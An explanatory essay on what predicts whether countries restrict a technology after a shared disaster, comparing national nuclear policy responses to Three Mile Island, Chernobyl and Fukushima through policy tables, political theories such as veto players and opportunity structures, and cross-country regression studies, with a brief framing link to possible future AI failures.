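# What predicts whether a country restricts a technology after a shared disaster

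## The same accident, different national decisions

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami struck north-eastern Japan and caused meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant. That July, the German parliament voted to close all of the country's reactors by the end of 2022. The governments of Britain, France and China checked the safety of their plants but kept their nuclear programs.

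Comparative political science tries to explain why countries facing similar problems choose different policies, including why governments respond so differently to the same disaster. A shared disaster is one accident or failure that governments in many countries observe at the same time, wherever the harm occurred. Nuclear accidents are the best-known examples. The question now extends to artificial intelligence (AI), because after a serious failure of a widely used AI system, many governments would face the decision of whether to restrict the technology at the same time. There is little evidence for predicting their decisions except what countries did after earlier disasters.

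### Three nuclear accidents

On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the operators misread what was happening, and one reactor partly melted down. The US nuclear regulator's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* reports that people in the area received, on average, less radiation than a chest X-ray gives, with no detectable effect on their health. The regulator nonetheless rewrote its requirements for plant design, operator training and emergency planning.

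On 26 April 1986, a power surge during a test destroyed a reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine, and a fire burned for ten days. Thirty workers died within weeks, and the authorities evacuated or later resettled about 335,000 people, according to *The Chernobyl accident*, a summary by UNSCEAR, the United Nations committee on the effects of radiation. By 2015, doctors had registered some 20,000 cases of thyroid cancer among people from the affected areas who were under 18 in 1986, and the committee judged that radiation probably caused a quarter of them, according to UN News' *One in four thyroid cancer cases registered near Chernobyl site* (2018).

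The tsunami knocked out the backup generators at Fukushima. Three reactors lost their cooling and melted down, and hydrogen explosions, broadcast worldwide, tore open the reactor buildings. More than 150,000 people had to leave their homes, according to *Impacts of the Fukushima Daiichi Accident on Nuclear Development Policies* (2017), a country-by-country survey by the Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), part of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The earthquake and tsunami killed over 18,000 people, but ten years later the UN Information Service (2021) reported no documented harm to residents' health that scientists could directly attribute to radiation.

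### What a shared disaster holds constant

The American response to Three Mile Island is hard to compare with the Italian response to Chernobyl because the accidents differed as well as the countries. A partial meltdown that injured nobody is a much weaker argument against reactors than a fire that spread fallout over a continent. Comparing two countries' responses to the same accident removes most of this difficulty because the event is roughly constant. Any difference in their responses must then come from the countries themselves or from how exposed each was to the accident.

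Exposure to Chernobyl's fallout varied from place to place across Europe because the fallout came down mainly where it rained as the cloud passed. But doses outside Belarus, Russia and Ukraine were low. UNSCEAR estimates that national averages there stayed below 1 millisievert in the first year, compared with a world average of 2.4 millisieverts a year from natural sources. After Fukushima, distance from the plant was a poor guide to what governments did. Neighboring South Korea kept its plan to build more reactors, while Germany, on the other side of Eurasia, shut eight.

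Physical danger at home is not a much better predictor. Armenia operates a reactor with no primary containment structure in an earthquake-prone region, and in 2014 its government reportedly decided to run it for ten more years. The European Union stress-tested all its reactors for floods and earthquakes, and the inspectors concluded that none needed to close for safety reasons. The tests ended after Germany had made its decision, so they cannot have guided it, but they suggest that German reactors were not in noticeably worse condition than French or Swedish ones.

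A shared disaster falls well short of an experiment, because countries aren't randomly assigned green parties or gas fields, and other events also affect their decisions. The NEA attributes cuts to nuclear plans in these years partly to the financial crisis of 2007–2009, weak electricity demand and cheap natural gas. In the United States, owners have announced 17 reactor closures since 2011, mostly citing market prices. In November 2011, Mexico's energy minister reportedly dropped plans for as many as ten new reactors, mainly, it seems, because large gas reserves had been discovered in the Gulf of Mexico. A researcher who looked only at the dates would attribute both the US closures and Mexico's decision to Fukushima, probably wrongly.

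### What counts as a restriction

A restriction is a binding public decision that limits building or using a technology. Restrictions come in very different strengths:

- New safety rules let the technology continue at a higher cost.
- A moratorium halts building or operation for a time.
- A ban on new plants leaves the existing ones running.
- A phase-out is a legal commitment to close all existing installations, either by a date or at the end of a set lifetime.

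A safety review alone does not count as a restriction on this scale. Almost every government with working reactors ordered one in 2011, so counting reviews would leave almost no difference between countries to explain.

Temporary pauses are harder to classify. Immediately after the accident, the Chinese government stopped approving new reactors and suspended earlier approvals for as many as 25. Approvals did not resume until late 2012, so for about a year and a half China had a stricter policy toward new plants than Sweden did. Building then picked up again, and by 2021 China's nuclear capacity had nearly quadrupled from its 2011 level, according to *The Fukushima Disaster Didn't Scare the World Off Nuclear Power* (Maizland, 2021). A study that classified countries in the summer of 2011 would therefore put China fairly close to Germany, while the same study in 2013 would put it with the countries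 that carried on.

The scale also ranks legal decisions, not their effects. Japan never legislated a phase-out, but a new regulator wrote much stricter rules, operators sought the consent of local governments before restarting reactors, and a court ordered two reactors to shut down again after they had won approval. In 2014 Japan generated no nuclear power, while Germany, which had a phase-out law, still got about 16% of its electricity from its remaining nine reactors. In March 2015 Japanese utilities decided to close five older reactors because the required safety upgrades would have cost more than the plants were worth.

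### Twelve countries before and after Fukushima

The table below shows policy in twelve countries on the day before the accident and two years after it. The nuclear shares are for 2010 and come from the International Atomic Energy Agency's yearbook, *Nuclear Power Reactors in the World* (2011). The policies come mainly from the Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), whose staff worked from news articles, press releases and government submissions. The NEA's mission includes helping its members develop nuclear power. Its mission and sources are some reason for caution about its general conclusion that Fukushima changed little, but less reason to doubt its record of which laws were in force.

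| Country | Nuclear share of electricity, 2010 | Policy on 10 March 2011 | Policy in March 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 28% | Phase-out law of 2002, relaxed in December 2010 by an average of 12 years per reactor | Eight reactors closed for good; the other nine to close by the end of 2022 |
| Belgium | 51% | Phase-out law of 2003 (closure at 40 years, no new plants); ten extra years for the three oldest reactors announced but never legislated | Phase-out by 2025 stands; extra years for only one of the three |
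| Switzerland | 38% | Replace old reactors with new ones; three applications pending | Applications cancelled; closure of existing reactors at 50 years proposed, not yet law |
| Italy | 0% | No reactors; government working to end a 20-year ban and start building by 2013 | Return to nuclear power rejected by referendum in June 2011 |
| Taiwan | 19% | Six reactors, two under construction, six more under consideration | All six to close at 40 years, between 2018 and 2025; the two new units in dispute |
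| Japan | 29% | Raise the share to about 50% by 2030 | Two reactors running, the rest offline; stricter safety rules in preparation |
| China | 2% | 28 reactors under construction; target of 80 gigawatts by 2020 | Approvals resumed under stricter rules; target of 58 gigawatts |
| United States | 20% | 104 reactors, one under construction | Orders for safety upgrades; work on four new reactors starting |
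| South Korea | 32% | Expand to 39 reactors by 2030 | Plan kept; new regulator and safety upgrades |
| France | 74% | 58 reactors, one under construction | No new limit in law; new president has pledged to cut the share to 50% by 2025 |
| Sweden | 38% | Law of 2010 allows replacement reactors, ending a 1980 ban on new plants | Law kept; state-owned utility has applied to build up to two |
| United Kingdom | 16% | Government support for new plants since 2006 | Unchanged |

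The choice of date in the "day before" column especially affects how the German case appears. A 2002 law committed Germany to leaving nuclear power and gave each reactor a quota of electricity equal to an average lifetime of 32 years. An extension of reactor lifetimes had been in force for about three months when the tsunami struck, and parliament cancelled it in July 2011. Germany made one of the sharpest turns in the table if its policy is compared with that of December 2010, but it returned roughly to its earlier position if the comparison starts in 2002. The NEA describes the whole effect as a matter of timing.

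Belgium had to do even less. Its government had promised the three oldest reactors ten more years but had not changed the law, which still required closure. After Fukushima, a Belgian politician who wanted to restrict nuclear power could achieve most of that by leaving the law unchanged. Based on cases like these, several researchers have claimed, in one form or another, that a country's earlier policy explains most of its response.

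Earlier policy does not explain every country's decision, though. Sweden had also just loosened an old commitment to give up nuclear power, and after the accident its government announced that it would not reconsider. Switzerland and Taiwan had no earlier phase-out to return to and had been planning for new reactors, but both reversed their policies within the year. The difference between Switzerland and Sweden is especially hard to explain, since each got 38% of its electricity from nuclear power and intended to replace its aging reactors with new ones. Eight months after Fukushima, Switzerland had abandoned its planned replacements, while Swedish law still allowed them.

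Two careful studies could easily code Switzerland's restrictions as of 2013 differently, depending on their definitions. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) described the Swiss decision as effectively phasing out nuclear power by 2034. But no law yet set a closing date for the existing plants, so on the scale above Switzerland had stopped new plants but only proposed a phase-out.

The table of twelve countries also makes restriction look much more common than it was, because nearly half of them restricted. At the end of 2010, thirty countries and territories had working reactors. Outside Japan, only four of them (Germany, Belgium, Switzerland and Taiwan) reacted within two years by committing to closures or cancelling planned replacements. Finland, Hungary, Romania and the Czech Republic continued with plans for new reactors. Among countries without reactors, the United Arab Emirates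 began building its first in 2012, while Kuwait abandoned a plan for four. A forecaster who knew only that a country had reactors should have predicted that it would keep them.

### Five possible explanations

Researchers have mostly looked to five features of a country to explain who restricts and who does not.

A country's *domestic industrial stake* in a technology is the jobs, revenue, investment and state interests that depend on it. The French nuclear industry, for example, employs about 200,000 people, and France has earned up to €3 billion a year selling electricity to its neighbors.

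A *substitute* is another way to get what the technology provides, at a cost the country will accept. Mexico had new gas fields, while the South Korean government defended its expansion plan by arguing that it had no viable alternative to nuclear power.

An *opposition movement* is a set of organized groups that were campaigning against the technology before the disaster, sometimes with a green party in parliament. Taiwanese campaigners were already opposing the two reactors under construction at Lungmen when the accident in Japan brought them many more supporters.

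*Veto points* are institutions whose agreement a government needs to change policy, such as a second chamber, a president, a court or a regional government. They make the status quo harder to change, whether it permits or restricts the technology. One chamber of the Swiss parliament resisted the phase-out that the other supported, while in Japan courts and local governments have delayed attempts to restart offline reactors.

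*Electoral timing* is how soon after the disaster decision-makers must face voters. Japan held its next general election in December 2012, twenty-one months after the accident, and the new government dropped its predecessor's plan to give up nuclear power. Italians voted in a referendum after only three months.

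## Why each factor should matter: the theories

Each of the five factors has a theory behind it, and all the theories assume that a disaster creates a chance to change policy. Political scientists call such a disaster a focusing event, meaning a sudden, harmful and widely reported event that puts a problem on the political agenda. The idea comes mainly from John Kingdon and Thomas Birkland. In Kingdon's account, problems, proposals and the political mood develop largely separately, and policy changes when somebody brings them together. The chance to do this, which he called a policy window, usually closes quickly.

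After a disaster, campaigners, companies and civil servants often present proposals they have been promoting for years as the solution. A reactor accident can support the case for closing reactors, giving the regulator more power, or replacing old reactors with safer new ones. The theory therefore predicts that policy is more likely to change after an accident, but it doesn't predict the direction of the change.

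The number of deaths is also a poor guide to the size of the opportunity. *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (Csereklyei, 2013) reviews psychological research in which people rated the risks of nuclear power as both dreaded and unknown, while experts rated them very differently. This helps explain why Three Mile Island could matter politically even though it injured nobody.

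*Focus On Fukushima* (2014), a conference paper on the International Atomic Energy Agency, reports that Birkland and others have found nuclear policy unlikely to change after an accident. They attribute this to competition between two organized camps, roughly pro-industry and pro-environment. But the paper also notes that similar camps competed over the agency's work on security and on safeguards (checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons), and both changed dramatically after a focusing event, so organized disagreement evidently doesn't always prevent change.

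Focusing-event theory would be wrong if countries changed their nuclear policies as often in ordinary years as in the years just after an accident. A decision to build more reactors after Fukushima would not contradict it, though, because the theory is compatible with every outcome among the twelve countries compared earlier. Explaining why those countries responded differently requires theories about who can use the opportunity an accident creates.

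### Why a large industry should prevent restriction

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a small group with a lot at stake organizes more easily than a large group whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a phase-out would cost four power companies €2 billion each and would be worth €200 to each of 80 million residents. The residents would gain €16 billion in total, twice the companies' combined loss. But a company could spend €20 million on lobbying, 1% of its potential loss. A resident who campaigns every weekend gains at most €200 and would get the same €200 if only other people campaigned, so most residents don't campaign.

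George Stigler, another economist, argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often obtain the regulation they want in exchange for votes and money. His argument suggests that established nuclear companies would accept strict licensing of new plants, which keeps competitors out, much more readily than the closure of their own plants. A country with a large stake in its nuclear industry should therefore be unlikely to phase out reactors, but it could still adopt new safety rules.

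A disaster weakens the industry's advantage for a while. Millions of people start paying attention without anyone organizing them, while the companies have as much to lose as before. If Olson was right, an industry should usually try to postpone the decision until the public loses interest.

The stake in a technology also includes what the state has invested in it. In *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, a draft study of 18 countries in the years before Chernobyl, Kolb expected campaigners to have more success preventing nuclear power than ending it. In Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg and Norway, opposition formed while nuclear power was still a plan, so abandoning it would have wasted little money and threatened few powerful people.

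One can also argue that a large industry makes restriction more likely, because more people live near a plant they could oppose, and they have more reason to worry about an accident at a similar one. Koopmans and Duyvendak (1995), in *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue*, checked this against opinion surveys from eight Western European countries and found nearly the reverse. Campaigners had the least success in convincing the public in France and Belgium, which got the largest shares of their electricity from nuclear power. Opposition was strongest in the Netherlands, Italy and Denmark, which had little nuclear power or none.

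Koopmans and Duyvendak's explanation is that public opinion followed policy. In 1978 opponents of nuclear power in France outnumbered supporters by 2 percentage points, while in Italy supporters led by 24 points. Over the following decade France built slightly more nuclear capacity than it had planned in 1974, and Italy closed all its plants. In the 1987 survey, supporters led by 3 points in France and opponents led by 46 in Italy. Koopmans and Duyvendak suggest that people stop seeing nuclear power as a problem when they see no chance of stopping it. This is plausible for France, but the Chernobyl accident, a year before the second survey, could account for much of the change in Italy, and the sample is only eight countries. If they are right, a large industry can not only lobby politicians but also make the public more accepting simply by existing.

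The choice of which industry to measure also matters. The political scientist Peter Gourevitch suggested that governments protect nuclear power most where the national energy sector is weak, because a country without strong oil companies needs the state to secure its energy. France fits this idea well. In *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest*, Kitschelt (1986) compared anti-nuclear movements in France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany. He rejected Gourevitch's idea because West Germany and Sweden also had fairly weak energy industries, yet retreated from a full commitment to nuclear power. He also found very similar alliances of pro-nuclear companies and officials in all four countries early in the conflict, so those alliances can't explain why the countries later diverged.

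If countries with large nuclear industries restricted nuclear power as often as countries with small ones, that would count against the lobbying theory. Belgium is already some evidence against it, since it relied heavily on reactors and still kept its phase-out law. But the share of a country's electricity that comes from nuclear power is only a rough measure of its stake in the industry, because a country can run many reactors without employing many people to design or build them.

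### Substitutes and rival producers

One reason the availability of a substitute could matter is cost. Replacing 100 terawatt-hours of nuclear electricity a year costs an extra €1 billion if the alternative is €10 more expensive per megawatt-hour, and €5 billion if it is €50 more expensive. A government might be willing to pay €1 billion a year to calm its voters but not €5 billion.

The other reason is lobbying by rivals. Stigler noted that an industry wants the state to suppress competing products, as butter producers want it to suppress margarine. By the same logic, companies that sell gas, coal or wind power could gain from restrictions on reactors. They are few and have a lot at stake, so they don't face the problem that keeps Olson's residents from taking part. An opposition movement allied with them would have money as well as public sympathy.

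Imports can help distinguish the two explanations. Cheap electricity from a neighboring country lowers the cost of closing reactors just as well as domestic gas does, but it creates no domestic gas companies to lobby for the closure. If countries with good access to imports restrict as readily as countries with rival producers at home, cost is probably what matters. Ownership can also help distinguish them, because a utility that owns both gas plants and reactors has little reason to campaign against either.

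Denmark is an apparent exception to the cost explanation. It depended on imported energy more than any of the other countries that Koopmans and Duyvendak compared, yet its public turned firmly against nuclear power and it gave up its plans for reactors. But imported coal or oil can replace a reactor, so a country that depends on imports may still have a substitute. The evidence against the explanation would be stronger if governments restricted just as often when the replacement was expensive as when it was cheap. Researchers would have to measure its price before the disaster, because a government that has decided to close its reactors will usually start subsidizing alternatives, and their lower price would then look like a cause of the decision.

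### Movements need institutions that let them in

Organized opponents matter after a disaster because they already have members, arguments and a target. When the Chernobyl accident happened in April 1986, the West German anti-nuclear movement was campaigning against a reprocessing plant at Wackersdorf in Bavaria, where 80,000 people had demonstrated less than a month earlier. Using newspaper reports, Koopmans and Duyvendak found that protests increased sharply in Germany after the accident but did not detectably change in the Netherlands, where the movement had largely dissolved after a failed campaign in 1981. Only a few dozen people came to the Dutch rallies.

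Protest does not always change policy, and Kitschelt's theory is about when it does. His term *political opportunity structure* covers the features of a political system that help or hinder a movement, and he divided them into two groups. Input structures determine how easily outsiders can get their demands heard. Output structures determine how well the state can carry out a policy once it has chosen one. His four countries fill all four combinations:

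| | Open to outside demands | Closed to outside demands |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong capacity to carry out policy** | Sweden | France |
| **Weak capacity to carry out policy** | United States | West Germany |

Movements should work mostly through official channels where the political system is open and turn to confrontation where it is closed. To win a new policy, a movement needs a state that is open to its demands and able to carry them out. Where the state is weak, a stalemate is more likely, with opponents delaying the government's program but not replacing it with their own.

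Kriesi argued in *The Political Opportunity Structure of New Social Movements* that a state is more open if it is federal, if its legislature and courts are independent of the executive, if its bureaucracy is fragmented, and if citizens can force a popular vote. But the same features make it harder for the state to act. Kriesi therefore expected movements in such countries to be fairly good at preventing what they oppose but bad at obtaining new policies. For example, *The Nuclear Power Controversy in Western Europe* reports that opponents in Germany used the courts and the federal system effectively to delay nuclear power. Yet Kitschelt knew of no case in West Germany or the United States in which an appeals court had permanently revoked a license to build or operate a reactor.

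The theory is hard to test because scholars disagree about what counts as openness. Kriesi classified Germany as quite open because of its federalism and strong courts, while Kitschelt classified it as closed. Meyer's 2004 review of the field, *Protest and Political Opportunities*, found that definitions of political opportunity vary greatly and that scholars disagree about how it affects movements. Kolb dropped the term because researchers had applied it to nearly everything around a movement. Instead, he scored each country's institutions on six items, including federalism, referendums and the number of parties.

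Even with a good measure, a correlation between movements and restrictions would be weak evidence that movements cause restrictions, because a public that already fears reactors will probably produce both a strong movement and a government willing to restrict reactors. The clearest evidence against the theory would be several countries with strong movements and open institutions that restricted no more often than countries with neither.

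### Elections and political self-interest

Politicians who face an election soon after a disaster should be more afraid of appearing to do nothing. Those in countries where the next election is three years away can expect voters to be thinking about something else by then. Csereklyei likewise notes that the influence of public pressure on nuclear policy depends partly on how close the next election is.

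However, an election does not have to lead to a restriction. Chernobyl happened shortly before a national election in the Netherlands, when the government was choosing a site for two new nuclear power stations. The right-wing government quickly postponed the decision and ordered new studies of whether the stations were safe and necessary. This left opponents without a target, which Koopmans and Duyvendak regard as one reason why so few people protested. Politicians under electoral pressure will probably look for the smallest step that voters will notice, and a postponement is a much smaller step than a phase-out.

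Parties want more than votes. Müller and Thurner (2017), in *Understanding Policy Reversals and Policy Stability*, listed vote-seeking, office-seeking and ideological goals separately among the possible causes of nuclear policy reversals, and other researchers have since tested such hypotheses. A party that wants votes should change its position before an election, while one that wants to be in government may change it just after, when it needs a green party as a coalition partner. *The Will of the People?*, a study of Sweden, attributes that country's repeated reversals to both party competition and changes of government.

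The Swedish political scientist Daniel Nohrstedt made the most direct claim about self-interest. He criticized the advocacy coalition framework for leaving it out. In that widely used theory, groups of politicians, officials and activists compete to turn shared beliefs into policy, and people rarely change their core beliefs, though a major shock may cause them to. As Csereklyei reports his argument, a shock is more likely to cause a major policy change if members of the governing coalition see a threat to their basic interests or an opportunity to advance them. His main example was the Swedish government's decision to hold a referendum on nuclear power after Three Mile Island, which he attributed mostly to image and short-term political interests.

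A politician who has learned something from an accident should keep the new position after the election and be able to name the evidence that changed it, while one who acted out of self-interest may drop it once the political danger has passed. But according to the summary of Nohrstedt's dissertation, *Crisis and Policy Reformcraft*, a combination of rational learning and strategy best explained why the Swedish government did not speed up its nuclear phase-out after Chernobyl.

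His claim also risks explaining too much, because he counted votes, office, policy goals and party unity as political interests, and almost any decision serves at least one of these. To test it usefully, a researcher would have to name the threatened interest before looking at what the government did. The simpler claim about timing is easier to refute, because it would fail if newly elected governments with years left in office restricted as often as governments about to face voters.

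### Veto players and the default

The best-known theory of veto points comes from the political scientist George Tsebelis, in *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995). He uses the broader term "veto player", which also covers the parties in a governing coalition. He assumes that each player has a preferred policy and accepts any change that brings policy closer to it.

Suppose restriction is measured on a scale from 0 (no limits) to 10 (immediate closure of everything), policy is now at 2, and three veto players prefer 3, 5 and 8. The player at 3 is one point away from current policy, so she gains only from outcomes between 2 and 4. The player at 5 gains from anything between 2 and 8, and the player at 8 gains from anything above 2. All three gain only from outcomes between 2 and 4, so the players at 5 and 8 can't get the stricter policies they prefer.

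The table shows what happens when the preferences or the starting point change.

| Policy if nobody acts | Preferences of the three veto players | Changes all three would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3, 5, 8 | To between 2 and 4 |
| 2 | 2, 5, 8 | None |
| 2 | 3, 9, 10 | To between 2 and 4 |
| 2 | 5, 7, 10 | To between 2 and 8 |
| 5 | 3, 5, 8 | None |
| 8 | 3, 5, 8 | None |

The limit depends on where policy starts and on the most reluctant veto player. If policy starts at *d* and that player prefers a stricter level *L*, the strictest acceptable policy is just below 2*L* − *d*. Moving the other two players from 5 and 8 to 9 and 10 therefore leaves the limit unchanged. But if a disaster moves all three players up two points, from 3, 5 and 8 to 5, 7 and 10, the limit rises from 4 to 8. For predicting a restriction, the disaster's effect on the most reluctant player's opinion is therefore what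 matters most, and politicians who already wanted a restriction matter little.

How much policy can change depends on veto players' preferences as well as their number. Tsebelis proved that adding a player never makes more changes possible, but it doesn't always make fewer possible. In the first example, a fourth player at 6 would make no difference, while a fourth player at 2.5 would lower the limit from 4 to 3. Policy cannot move if it starts anywhere from the lowest preference to the highest, so players who disagree more keep a wider range of policies in place. Divisions inside a chamber or party, however, generally leave more room for change. A government with no other veto players can adopt the policy it prefers, but its successor can reverse it just as easily.

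The last row of the table is particularly important for phase-outs. Policy starts at 8, and two of the three players want to loosen it, but the player at 8 already has the policy she wants and refuses. Tsebelis mostly wrote about the status quo but noted that "default solution" is the more general term. The default is the legal position that holds if nobody acts, and it can differ from current practice. In 2011, for example, Belgium's reactors were running under a law that required their closure.

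So veto points protect the default, which helps the industry when the default is to continue and hurts it when the default is to close. A study that counts veto points without recording the default could easily miss even a strong effect, because countries where veto points blocked new restrictions would cancel out countries where they blocked the removal of old ones. The theory would be wrong if large departures from the default were as common in countries with several sharply opposed veto players as in countries with only one.

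### Federalism as access and as obstacle

Federalism, a second chamber and strong courts have opposite effects in the two institutional theories. Kolb counted them as points of access that make a country more vulnerable to a movement. In Tsebelis's theory, a second chamber or a regional government with a veto can make a policy harder to change but never easier.

Kriesi's distinction between preventing a policy and obtaining one resolves much of the conflict. A movement that wants to stop a planned reactor needs only one institution to refuse, so each additional institution gives it another chance, while a movement that wants to close working reactors needs every institution to agree. Federal countries should therefore cancel new plants more readily than they close old ones. Switzerland fit this pattern after Fukushima, at first giving up only its planned reactors. Germany is also federal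 and has strong courts, yet it shut eight working reactors almost at once. According to veto-player theory, this should have been possible only if even the most reluctant German veto player had come to prefer a stricter policy.

Federalism may help to change such preferences. After Chernobyl, the West German government announced that there was no acute health danger, but it could not make state and local authorities agree. Several banned eating fresh vegetables, closed playgrounds and swimming pools, and canceled sports events. In France, the authorities claimed that the radioactive cloud had stopped at the border, and hardly anyone with official standing contradicted them. Koopmans and Duyvendak recall that children in the German town of Kehl were not allowed to play on the grass and the local lettuces stayed in the ground, while across the Rhine in Strasbourg the authorities declared very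 similar lettuces harmless. Tsebelis's model takes each veto player's preferences as given, so it leaves out any effect federalism had on how dangerous people believed the accident to be.

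## Statistical studies across many countries

If the theories are right, countries with a large nuclear industry, plenty of gas or many veto points should have reacted to the accidents differently from other countries. Researchers have looked for such differences with regression, which estimates how an outcome varies with one feature of a country while holding other measured features constant. Most researchers counted reactors, because the International Atomic Energy Agency records when each one started construction and operation. A similar record of nuclear laws would be more useful, but it would have to be compiled country by country.

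### Reactor construction after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

*Measuring the impact of nuclear accidents on energy policy* (Csereklyei, 2014) used data on 31 countries from 1965 to 2009 and found that reactor construction fell worldwide after Chernobyl but not after Three Mile Island. Csereklyei measured construction by the capacity of the reactors each country started building each year. She related this capacity to the country's energy consumption and construction starts in the previous year, and to an indicator for each accident, which equals 1 in the years when the accident may have had an effect and 0 otherwise.

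In her 2013 working paper, Csereklyei estimated a coefficient of −0.82 for Chernobyl, or −0.54 when she allowed for a steady downward trend in construction. Both estimates are very unlikely to be due to chance. The corresponding coefficients for Three Mile Island were −0.02 and −0.15, which could easily be due to chance.

The size of these effects is hard to interpret because the outcome is a logarithm and at least half of the observations are years in which a country started nothing. Suppose a country starts either one 1,000-megawatt reactor or none each year. Csereklyei added one megawatt to every figure before taking logarithms, so the outcome is ln(1,001), about 6.9, in a year with a start and ln(1), which is 0, in a year without one. A fall of 0.82 in the average therefore means 0.82/6.9, or about 12 fewer starts per 100 years. The country would lose roughly one reactor every eight years,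 or one every thirteen years if the true coefficient is −0.54. Csereklyei's reading of −0.82, that countries would have started 82% more capacity a year without Chernobyl, is a poor approximation for such a large coefficient, especially with so many zeros.

She also let the effect of each accident last for a different time in each country. The three accidents were Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and the 1969 accident at Lucens in Switzerland. For every country she ran 30,504 regressions, one for each combination of durations, and kept the combination that fit best. In the United States, Three Mile Island had a coefficient of −7.72 that lasted until the data ended, while Chernobyl's was about zero. The effect of Chernobyl wore off by 1995 in China and by 2005 in South Korea, but it lasted through 2009 in Germany, Belgium and Canada. The duration of Chernobyl's effect had no visible relationship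 with the distance from Chernobyl to a country's capital.

Choosing the best-fitting years and then testing the effect in those same years makes the results look more certain than they are. Csereklyei warns that some results are also implausible. For example, her method estimates that the Lucens accident reduced construction in China until 2004. For Sweden, the best-fitting effect of Three Mile Island is a large increase in construction through 1980, because Swedish companies started building reactors in those years. Sweden's ban on new plants, its strongest restriction, also dates from 1980, so the method shows an increase in construction in the same period that the country restricted it.

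Fuhrmann (2011), in *Splitting Atoms*, reached a different conclusion about Three Mile Island. He used data on 123 countries from 1965 to 2000 to estimate how likely a country was to build a nuclear power plant. According to Csereklyei, he found that construction became significantly less likely after both Three Mile Island and Chernobyl.

The results probably differ because the studies time the accidents' effects differently. Earlier researchers generally assumed that an accident affected every country for the same number of years, or until their data ended. But construction starts had been falling worldwide since 1977, two years before Three Mile Island, as utilities faced high inflation, expensive loans and weak growth in demand. A researcher who keeps an accident indicator on from 1979 onward will attribute much of that decline to the accident. Csereklyei's method can switch the indicator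 off as soon as building resumes, which creates the opposite problem, or use it to fit a boom, as it did for Sweden. Her data also leave out plants that were abandoned during construction after Three Mile Island. So Fuhrmann probably overstates the effect of that accident outside the United States, and Csereklyei may understate it. Both find that construction fell after Chernobyl.

### Did democracies react more strongly?

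A worldwide average doesn't show which countries reacted. In *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) split 34 countries that have had a nuclear power plant by type of government and measured how much the number of operating reactors changed each year. Fifteen counted as democracies because they scored at least 8 out of 10 in 1985 on Polity IV, a widely used rating of political systems.

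After Chernobyl, growth in the number of reactors slowed much more in the democracies than in the other countries (first two columns of figures in the table below). In the simplest model, the average democracy added 0.696 fewer reactors a year than before the accident, while the rate in the other countries hardly changed. The gap remained when Makarin and colleagues controlled for income per person or gave each country its own long-term trend.

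| Model | Democracies: change in reactors added per year | Other countries: change in reactors added per year | Democracies: change as % of reactors in 1985 | Other countries: change as % of reactors in 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest | −0.696 | +0.012 | −3.6% | +0.3% |
| Controlling for income | −1.189 | −0.277 | −6.1% | −7.6% |
| Separate trend for each country | −1.006 | −0.295 | −5.1% | −8.1% |

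Part of the gap arises because the democracies started with more reactors. They had 294 of the world's 363 reactors in 1985, or about 20 each, while the other countries had fewer than 4 each. A country that has been adding a reactor every year can slow down by one reactor a year, but a country that has been adding one every five years can slow down by at most 0.2 a year. The last two columns therefore divide each group's change by the number of reactors it had in 1985. By this measure, democracies still slowed more than the other countries in the simplest model, but slightly less in the other two models.

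The models that control for income or trends are probably better, since many of the poorer countries grew much richer after 1986 and would have wanted more electricity anyway. If so, there is little evidence here that democracies reacted more strongly for their size. The division is rough, though, because some countries in the second group had no reactors in 1985.

That group is also an odd mix. Russia, Ukraine, Lithuania and Armenia count as four countries, although in 1986 they were all part of the Soviet Union and Moscow controlled their nuclear program. South Korea and Taiwan count as non-democracies for the whole period, although both have since become firmly democratic.

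The number of operating reactors also lags behind decisions to build them. In *Global Divergence in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, Benson (2022) reports that a reactor of about one gigawatt took 86 months on average from the first concrete to commercial operation. Eighty-six months after the Three Mile Island accident was late May 1986, one month after Chernobyl. If American companies had stopped starting reactors on the day of the Three Mile Island accident, the number in operation would therefore have kept growing until about the time of Chernobyl. Makarin and colleagues point out that the American total rose steeply after 1979 and stopped rising after Chernobyl, and they attribute the halt to Chernobyl. Csereklyei's data on construction starts are better evidence of when companies made their decisions, and they point to Three Mile Island.

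Makarin and colleagues also estimate that Chernobyl led the world to build 389 fewer reactors, a number larger than the total running in 1985. They multiplied the average fall of 0.301 reactors per country per year by 34 countries and 38 years. This assumes that without the accident, countries would have kept adding reactors at their earlier rate throughout that period. That may not hold for France, for example, which by the mid-1980s already got about two-thirds of its electricity from nuclear power and sometimes had to run its plants below capacity.

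A regression covering 90 countries found that nuclear policy changed less after Fukushima where citizens had a strong voice and could hold their government accountable. It changed more in countries with open media and political stability. These data seem to contradict the claim that democracies react more strongly.

Both results can be true because Makarin and colleagues measured reactors over several decades, while the regression on Fukushima measured policy changes after one accident. By 2011 most of the older democracies had built almost nothing for twenty-five years, so they had few planned reactors left to cancel. The samples also differ. Only thirty countries and territories had working reactors, so at least sixty of the 90 could change only their plans, and dropping a plan, as Kuwait did, is much easier than closing a plant.

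Accountability is also difficult to separate from open media and stable politics, since the same countries tend to have all three. The coefficient on accountability comes from comparing the few countries that are equally open and stable but differ in how much voice citizens have. Outside Japan, the four places that committed to closures or cancelled planned replacements soon after Fukushima were all democracies, but most democracies with reactors did neither. Democracy therefore looks more like a condition that makes restriction possible than a predictor of it.

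### Renewable energy and natural disasters

Governments can also respond to a nuclear accident by promoting other energy sources. *Do we need disasters to adopt more environmental policies?* (2020) counts the renewable-energy policies in force in each of 34 OECD countries from 1980 to 2015. The number rose after nuclear accidents. The effect faded over about seven years, although some of the increase was permanent.

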